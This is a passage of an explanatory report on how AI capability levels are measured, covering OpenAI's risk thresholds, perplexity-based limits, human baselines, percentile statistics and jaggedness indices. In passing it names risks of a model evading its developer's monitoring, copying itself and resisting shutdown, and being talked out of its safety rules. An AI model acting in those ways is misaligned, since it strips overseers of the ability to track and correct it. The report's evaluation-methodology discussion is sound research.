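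They also avoid the question of how many tasks count as "most". A company that wants to know whether its model can break into a browser needs good tests in that one domain and a way to combine their results, which is a much smaller problem than building a benchmark of all human cognitive work.

Rating each domain separately can hide dangers that come from combinations of capabilities. A model that was moderately good at both hacking and deceiving people might carry out a fraud that neither skill would allow alone. OpenAI addresses one such combination explicitly. A model with High cyber capabilities that could also carry out long plans without human direction might evade the company's own monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. OpenAI therefore calls for an additional report on safeguards against misalignment when a model has this autonomy and is High or Critical in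 any tracked domain.

### Dangers that nobody listed

The main drawback of separate thresholds is that they cover only the dangers somebody has thought to include. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks.

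The requirement that a danger be measurable is the hardest to defend. A company can't set a useful threshold for a danger it can't test for, but that doesn't make the danger smaller. OpenAI partly allows for this with "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to help with nuclear weapons. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also excludes slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in news, if people could still repair it.

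Lists of dangers also differ between documents from the same company. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and handles it through rules for how its models should behave and how people may use them. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) wrote it to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. A model with no High or Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework could therefore still pose a risk that OpenAI discusses elsewhere.

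According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear when the logarithm of the company's models' perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be. They aren't on any list, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adopts the idea and calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike a domain threshold, a general limit of this kind could make developers stop before an unexpected ability appeared, but it couldn't show whether that ability would be in chemistry, hacking or something harmless.

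Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR commentator who doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but prefers it to computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in a perplexity limit. Developers test perplexity on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and near that minimum, a small drop may correspond to a large gain in ability. Perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after a model's initial training. For example, letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, so a model could stay within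 the limit and still become Critical in cybersecurity.

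## Human performance as the reference for each level

Levels with names like "Expert" and "Superhuman" compare a system with people, so they require a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A system's level can change depending on whom researchers recruit for the baseline, how long they give participants, how they pay them and which tools they allow.

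### Building a human baseline

The human reference can vary greatly depending on who is measured. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks to calculate METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. As a check, they gave several real issues from their own code repository to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so a model that fixed it could get credit for a 5-minute task or an 81-minute one, depending on whose time was used.

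Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers overall, probably because they didn't know the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may correspond better to a capable newcomer's work than to an experienced insider's.

Pay affects how hard people try and when they give up. METR's contractors earned bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than others, so they could often expect to earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' own time horizon at only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already overtaken the professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure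 artificially low and attribute many of the failures to the payment scheme.

Other researchers pay participants differently. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological skills, paid people for each completed challenge, however long they took within a five-hour limit. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests behaviour in games where players' interests partly conflict, plans to pay 50 easily recruited people by the hour, and warns that they don't represent the general population. The neighbouring field of human-AI decision-making has no settled practice either. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers in that field and found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus.

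Researchers also have to decide what to do with failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues calculated the length of a task from successful attempts only. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, did the same, and its human participants succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts. The people who would have needed the longest often give up, so leaving out failed attempts makes the task look shorter than it is and understates the ability of a model that completes it.

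Time limits can be just as hard to match. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours for three tasks, while the model gave one response per run.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, recruitment and resources, and how their conditions differed from the model's. These details help readers judge whether the baseline favours the people or the model, although reporting them doesn't fix a poor baseline.

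### Percentiles and distances

Once the people have scores, a ladder like Google DeepMind's places a system by the percentage of them it outperforms. Because percentiles are only ranks, the levels need not be equally far apart in ability. If scores follow a normal curve, the usual cut points fall as follows:

| Percentile | Standard deviations above the mean | Score if the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 | People who do better |
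|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 119 | 1 in 10 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 135 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 146 | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes 1.28 standard deviations, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes just over 1 more, although it spans only 9 percentile points instead of 40. People's scores are close together near the middle, so a small gain there overtakes many of them. The ten points from the 50th to the 60th percentile cover only a quarter of a standard deviation, while the ten from the 89th to the 99th cover 1.1.

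Percentiles can make steady progress look like it is slowing. Suppose a system starts at the median and improves by half a standard deviation every year. Its percentile rises from 50 to 69, then to 84, 93, 98 and finally 99.4. It gained 19 points in the first year and less than 2 in the fifth, but its ability rose by the same amount each year.

The normal curve is also an assumption. Kwa and colleagues found that the times people took on a task were roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times followed a normal curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies or divides the time by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, someone at the 90th percentile is 2.4 times as fast as the median person, and someone at the 99th is five times as fast.

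Changing the reference population can move a system much further than any of this. Suppose all adults take a tax-law exam, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Tax lawyers, who make up one adult in a thousand, have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. A system that scores 75 is 2.5 standard deviations above the general mean and above the 99th percentile of adults. But it is 0.6 standard deviations below the lawyers' mean, at about their 27th percentile. With Google DeepMind's cut points, the same score puts the system at Level 4 relative to all adults and Level 1 relative to tax lawyers.

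Morris and colleagues would use the lawyers as the reference group, since they compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill. But skilled people also differ in ability. The olympiad study uses two reference points, the average contestant and the average gold medallist, and even the average contestant is an exceptional programmer by most standards.

### The problem of the maximum

A random sample is a good way to estimate the median of a population. It is a poor way to find the best person, who is almost certainly not in the sample. The best score in the sample also tends to rise as researchers test more people. For a normal curve, its expected value is roughly as follows:

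| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

A system that scores 3.0 would usually outperform everyone in a sample of 100 people and lose to at least one person in a sample of 10,000. If "Superhuman" means beating everyone in the sample, a developer could reach that level by testing fewer people.

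Beating everyone in a sample also doesn't show that a system would beat everyone in the population. Suppose a system outperforms all 100 people in a random sample. If 3% of the population could beat it, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The usual 95% standard therefore can't rule out that 3% of adults, or 150 million out of five billion, are better. Testing 1,000 people would reduce this to about 15 million.

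Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Researchers often estimate uncertainty by resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the results they already have. This doesn't help much with a maximum, because no new sample can contain a better score than the best one observed. In Burnell and colleagues' own example, an extremely capable system scores at the 99th percentile instead. Estimating that percentile still takes a large sample, since 100 randomly chosen people have a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%.

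Chess is an exception because, unlike most tasks in AI tests, it has a world championship. Tournaments and ratings identify the strongest players, so a program that consistently beats the world champion very probably beats everyone else.

The same problem affects small comparisons. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task and compared their scores with the average score of three successful attempts by an AI agent. The agent did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks. But if human and agent scores followed the same normal distribution, the better of two human attempts would still beat the average of three agent attempts about 70% of the time.

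### Recalibrating to the whole world

Most baselines come from people who were easy to test, such as students, colleagues, and online workers in rich Western countries. A score that is average among them may be unusual worldwide. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole world population as the common reference.

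Romero and colleagues start with scales that rate how much of an ability, such as attention or knowledge, a question requires, from 0 to 5 and above. The original scales assume that success becomes about ten times rarer with each level, so 10% to 100% of people succeed in the lowest band, 1% to 10% in the next, and 0.1% to 1% in the one after that. They call this factor the base and set out to check whether ten is right for each ability.

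To do that, they need to know what share of humanity would answer a question correctly, which nobody has measured. They collected text-only questions with known success rates from five sources:

| Source | People tested | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | Mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | Mathematics and science |
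| ICAR | Mainly students and young adults, many of them in the United States | Letter and number series; verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people in the United Kingdom, from a study of adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 reasoning questions in two minutes |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and United Kingdom | Arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text transformations |

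They then used language models to account for people who hadn't taken the tests. Each model received a question, its correct answer, a description of the test takers, and their success rate. It then estimated how often a random person anywhere in the world would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. For example, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his pace. Only 19% of the pupils got it right, and the model had to estimate how everyone else would do, including people who left school decades ago or never went.

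Romero and colleagues couldn't check these world estimates directly, so they tested five models on an easier problem. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, and their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.92 or higher. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.71.

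The TIMSS results look worse when compared with simply assuming that everyone does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, that assumption gives an average error of about 7 points, and the language models did better. On TIMSS, it gives an average error of about 13 points, lower than three of the five models, and a correlation of 0.83, higher than all of them. The comparison is rough because the averages cover the subgroups in different ways, but the models don't seem to have added much on TIMSS.

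The results also varied by country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in another that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that this shows the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. Even if they are right, most people live outside the countries where the method works best, and the models have to supply those people's results.

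To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues took the questions that mainly demanded a given ability, averaged their estimated difficulty at each level, and fitted a straight line. The fit column gives R², the share of the variation in those averages that the line explains.

| Ability or demand | Base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a competent person) | 32 | About 1,000 times | 0.65 |
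| Attention | 17 | About 300 times | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 times | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times | 0.77 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 times | 0.67 |

If these figures are roughly right, two levels of attention are a much larger increase than two levels of comprehension, so a system at Level 3 on both would not be equally far ahead of people on both. Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in their other abilities.

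The individual bases are less certain. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the one for social reasoning slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions. A base close to 1 may mean that the higher levels are not much harder, as Romero and colleagues conclude, or that the ratings don't track difficulty well on these questions. The base for spatial reasoning is especially doubtful because the researchers removed every question that needed a picture.

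Using all of humanity as the reference also makes the average easier for a system to reach than if the reference were healthy, educated adults, because the world population includes babies and people with dementia. Suppose 60% of people over ten can answer a question, but the youngest fifth of the population can't. Including those children lowers the success rate from 60% to 48%, so the typical person goes from passing to failing. Burnell and colleagues avoid this by sampling only adults with a secondary education.

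Romero and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it matters less than it seems. They use the world population only to set the units, much as people once used the size of the Earth to define the metre. Researchers can then compare 15-year-olds, surgeons and AI systems on the same scale. This is a good answer if people report the whole comparison, but "above the world average" still isn't a demanding standard for a medical system.

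### Tools and teams

A model with a search engine will probably beat a person without one on a history quiz, but the result is weak evidence of which of them remembers more history. Burnell and colleagues point out that such a test measures the model's ability to search. They would evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, and at least give people the same tools the system is expected to use.

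Recent human baselines differ on whether people may use AI. ABC-Bench allowed people to use the internet but not AI, and required freelancers hired through one platform to run screen-capture software so that researchers could check. AppSci-Bench let people use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, with the same Claude Opus 4.8 model that the agent used. Its comparison therefore shows roughly what a person adds to the model, which can help an employer decide whether to keep someone in charge of it. It doesn't show how the model compares with an unaided programmer.

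It makes sense to test both people and AI systems without a search engine when the goal is to measure memory or reasoning. When the goal is to decide whether a system should take over a job, it makes more sense to compare it with people working as they do now, increasingly with AI.

Some tools change a score so much that the model's contribution is hard to identify. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests people and AI systems on small games that come without instructions. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers developed using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The test's designers excluded such harnesses from the official results at launch to measure the system's intelligence rather than that of the people who prepared it.

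A human baseline can unintentionally measure a group's performance rather than an individual's. ARC-AGI-3's designers report that humans can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. If exactly two had completed each game, the average person would have solved only 20% of the games they tried. The real figure is higher, because six or more people solved many of the games, but "100%" still describes what people can do collectively. An AI system that solved 80% might be better than any individual tester.

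Some definitions of ASI use an organisation instead of an individual as the top reference, which makes sense for work as large as designing an airliner. But organisations are hard to sample. Only a few companies make large airliners, and none is likely to spend years repeating its work as a test. For such tasks, setting a standard for the result, such as an aircraft that meets safety and fuel requirements, is more practical than ranking the system by percentile.

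### Abilities that people lack

Critics object that human-centred scales measure machines by how closely they resemble people. Burnell and colleagues list some abilities that have no human counterpart, including perceiving the world through LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) and generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing it, whereas people must read it by sight or touch. A ladder built from human abilities may leave such skills out or treat them as odd versions of human ones.

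Human scales also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. Two chess programs that beat every person both score 100%, even if one wins every game against the other. Romero and colleagues' scale extends further than percentiles because its levels measure how rare success is, but with a base of ten, only about one living person would succeed at Level 10. Nobody would succeed at higher levels, so those levels need some other meaning.

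For text, Burnell and colleagues compare results instead of senses, so an AGI should understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it, however the words reach the system. This comparison works for any task that people can also do. For LiDAR, engineers can measure the error in centimetres without a human comparison.

How hard a task is for people is still a useful guide to how hard it is for machines, at least in some fields. In Kwa and colleagues' software tasks, the time people needed explained about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates. This strongly supports using human time to rank software tasks, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would hold for perception or social skills.

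Human comparisons are useful in practice because many decisions are about people. Romero and colleagues argue that policymakers need them to judge risks and to see which jobs AI could automate. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for instance, depends on whether a model gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training, so testers have to know what that person could do without it. An employer wants to know how a system compares with the staff who do the work now. A court deciding whether a hospital was negligent in relying on an AI diagnosis might ask what a competent doctor would have concluded. Each of these comparisons requires a different group of people, and the world average is not the right reference for any of them.

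## Measuring how uneven a system's abilities are

When researchers compare an AI system with people on many tasks, the results usually vary widely from task to task. People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. Someone who can answer doctoral-level science questions can almost always count how many times two lines cross. As Toner notes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), the best models of late 2024 got about half of such science questions right but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice.

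A ladder that gives each system a single level hides how uneven the system's abilities are, so several groups have tried to measure the unevenness directly or to report many scores side by side.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known case in 1988. He observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still largely holds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks while results on software tests have risen sharply.

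Gaps within office work are harder to predict. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After a warm-up task without AI, each consultant worked without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that version and a short guide to writing prompts.

About half of them developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise the head of a fictional company on which brand had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

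| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: rated coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster, and produced work of 32% higher quality on average. On the brand task, they were wrong more often, but their answers were rated more coherent, so a client would have had little warning of the errors. The GPT-4 group that was also given the guide did worst, though with about 120 people in each group, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

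The experiment shows that the frontier was uneven but not how uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed and pretested the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the result can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks. The experiment also measured people using GPT-4, who may have trusted it too much, and the model is now three and a half years old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends using each new model to retest any finding that AI can't do something.

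In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", his term for the way models solve complex mathematics problems but fail at very easy ones. His example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note on the history of the term, records that Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy then doubted that he had come up with the word independently.

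In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies unevenness on a smaller scale. A model can answer one question correctly and give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one, and a change in wording or formatting may flip the result. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose two models each answer 90% of tax questions correctly. If one fails only on questions about trusts and the other fails unpredictably, an accountant can rely on the first for everything except trusts but has to check every answer from the second.

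*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects further kinds of jaggedness from recent papers, including models that become less accurate when they reason for longer. It describes the systematic study of jaggedness as being at an early stage.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a single number for how uneven a model is. Testers give the model and a group of people the same tasks. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

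z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. The testers then clip each z-score to the range from −C to C. If C is 3, a z-score of 8 counts as 3 and one of −5 counts as −3. Without clipping, one vastly superhuman result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no person can do could produce an infinite score.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

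J = √( Σ (z′ − z̄′)² / N )

J runs from 0 to C. A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them, so J measures unevenness rather than ability.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's Gemini models. Its mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils. Its visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

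| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. Relative to people, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 3 standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual reasoning, so its J was 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro the gap was 1.82, so its J was 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks, and its abilities were more even because it improved more at visual reasoning, where the older model was weaker.

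Two tasks aren't enough to establish a trend, since another pair might have shown the opposite. Morris and colleagues use the case only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real profiles to later research.

The mathematics baseline also comes from experts, while the visual one comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults had taken the mathematics test too and averaged 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

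Part of the drop may come from the tests' maximum scores. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, which gives a J of 0.47. Any model that gets close to full marks on both will look fairly smooth, even if its abilities are very uneven on harder problems.

Clipping can have the same effect. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in vision, which gives a J of 2. Its successor is 10 above in mathematics and level with people in vision. The gap between the two abilities has grown from 4 to 10, but J falls to 1.5 because the 10 is counted as 3. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th or the 99.9th, or using a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme scores.

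The index also depends on which tasks are tested. If testers added three more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 1.99, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.20, even though the model had not changed. A list of cognitive abilities is conveniently short, with perhaps ten to twenty entries. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them. A list based on what people currently use AI for would suit policymakers, but it would lag behind the technology and keep changing.

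Models with the same index can also require very different precautions. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is highly persuasive but often gets facts wrong, and another that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules. Both models might have a J of 1.5, so anyone choosing safeguards needs the full profile.

### Floors, spikes and AGI

Morris and colleagues still find levels of AGI useful. They treat a system's level as the floor of its general ability, with some specific abilities well above it. A model can therefore be human-level on average and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human has.

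Whether a system's level is a floor on its abilities depends on how the ladder combines results across tasks. Google DeepMind's matrix gives a system the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could have some abilities far below Competent.

Spikes could have large effects before any system reaches AGI. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work slows much of AI research, so a model that is excellent at coding could speed up the field even if its research ideas are poor. They expect smaller effects from a system whose floor is still at the Emerging level, because most work needs at least some memory and planning. They leave open whether a system with a Competent floor and the right spikes might have effects that people had expected only from higher levels.

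They also suggest that unevenness could make a system either safer or more dangerous. A system with large gaps depends on people to fill them, which makes it harder for the system to carry out a long plan alone. But a system with superhuman skill in one area and little common sense might cause serious accidents. They expect very uneven systems to complement workers. More even systems might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly.

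Morris and colleagues call for research to test these hypotheses. They regard a rising floor as an early warning that dangerous spikes may follow, but they also warn that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor. A regulator would therefore have to track both the floor and the spikes.

### Ten faculties instead of one level

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, report a profile of a system's abilities instead of a level. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience.

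| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer |
| Attention | Concentrating on the relevant parts of a task |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
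| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding good solutions in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding well |

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other faculties. All ten describe what a system achieves, whatever mechanism it uses.

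Testers would give the system several tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should stay private so that the answers don't end up in any model's training data, and an outside organisation should audit both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the profile then shows the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms.

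A system below the median adult on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues show three profiles, all of hypothetical systems. They judged existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers to fill those gaps. Schemes that have produced measured profiles include the ten abilities that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored in 2025 and the ADeLe scales, which rate what each task demands.

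An average score for a faculty is informative in people because those who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. Models may not follow this pattern. A system at the 95th percentile in reasoning overall could still fail at comparing two decimals, and the profile wouldn't show it. Burnell and colleagues recognise that a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. They want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

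Time limits can also change a system's profile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison from the 2025 AI Index in which the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research task. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. A profile based on either limit alone would have been misleading. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed separately, and insist that companies still test a system on the actual work before deploying it.

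### The OECD's nine ladders

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses nine ladders side by side, set out in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025). Seven cover a single area each: vision, language, creativity, manipulation, problem solving, robotic intelligence and social interaction. The eighth combines critical thinking and metacognition, and the ninth combines memory, learning and knowledge.

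Each ladder has five levels, ordered by how hard the tasks are for AI. Level 1 covers solved problems, such as finding information with Google Search, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs reliably. Experts use their judgement to rate abilities that lack good tests, such as creativity and social interaction.

The OECD placed AI between Levels 2 and 3 across the nine scales. It finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 and are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledges that the indicators need to reflect the systems of 2025 and promises an update in early 2026.

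The nine ratings also describe the state of the art in each field, not one system. The best language model and the best robot arm both contribute, so the ratings together can look more capable than any system that exists. This makes sense for a government that wants to know what is technically possible, but it doesn't measure how uneven a particular model's abilities are.

Equal levels on two scales don't mean that AI is equally close to people in both. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. AI is also often faster and more accurate than people at bottom-level tasks, but a scale that ends at full human ability can't show this.

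The OECD suggests Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of the scales measure manipulation and robotics, so a system without a body couldn't qualify, whereas the Google DeepMind matrix covers only non-physical tasks.

Separate ladders are especially useful for comparing AI with jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the nine scales to what each occupation requires. It finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of work that depends on contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. Some occupations are exposed mostly to language systems and others to robots, which a single level would not show.

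### Why abilities develop unevenly

Toner thinks AI abilities are uneven mainly because some tasks are easier to check than others. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, and a computer can quickly check a mathematical result or run a program, but nobody can score a business strategy until years later. Morris and colleagues likewise suspect that training on checkable rewards may make models more jagged, while more varied training data might make them less so.

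The information a task requires can also be hard to put into text. A codebase is already text, so a developer can paste it into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at a university. That job involves awkward websites, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to call for an exception. Physical work adds another barrier, as do opponents who try to trick the system, so the same model may work well for a team of scientists and badly for an army.

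In *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick adds that language models don't permanently remember what they learn on the job. A model may need the same correction every time, while a new employee can avoid repeating a mistake the next day.

Shu and Wei (2026) formalize the idea of uneven training in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Training changes a model in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on the training objective. An ability improves only if those steps also help it. If an objective gives long-range consistency a weight of 0.05, and nothing else in the objective helps with consistency, it will improve a twentieth as fast as it would with a weight of 1. Shu and Wei predict that larger models with the same narrow objective will get better overall but stay uneven, and that adding objectives for neglected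 abilities will help.

Much of this follows from their assumption that each ability's gains are roughly proportional to its share of the training effort. They also define jaggedness differently from Morris and colleagues, as how much the gains differ between abilities, with no comparison to people. If a model's weakest ability improved much faster than its strongest, they would count this as jagged growth even though the model's abilities became more even.

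In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested a related idea on very small neural networks. The networks saw a series of boards, each with numbers in five slots, and had to predict the type of the next board. Only the total in the first slot mattered. A high total switched a hidden mode on, a low one switched it off, and one in between left it unchanged. The mode determined the probabilities for the next board.

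The networks learned mainly the arithmetic they needed. Tsiokos trained a simple classifier to read the totals from each network's internal state. It recovered the first slot's total 97–98% of the time but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks' average error was tiny, yet on some constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25. This is the difference between the two modes, so the error is equivalent to predicting as if the sequence were in the other mode.

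Many of the networks' mistakes involved totals close to the cutoffs between low, middling and high. Giving the networks the exact totals didn't eliminate every mistake, so faulty arithmetic was only part of the cause. Because Tsiokos knew the correct answer for every possible board, the experiment gives unusually clear evidence that a network trained for one skill can learn the underlying skills unevenly. Whether this also explains failures in large language models is untested.

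### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

The evidence is thin and mixed. The two Gemini models became smoother on two tests, partly because scores on one of them were close to the maximum. Mollick describes a map of AI abilities on which reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning improved rapidly while memory hardly changed. The low success rate of household robots suggests that the gap between digital and physical work is still wide. Answering the question properly would require results for several generations of models on the same broad set of tasks, with comparable human groups and enough hard questions to keep scores below the maximum.

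Some researchers expect the gaps to close. Toner describes the argument that AI able to automate AI research could fix whatever AI is bad at, but doubts that the gaps will close soon. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses this way.

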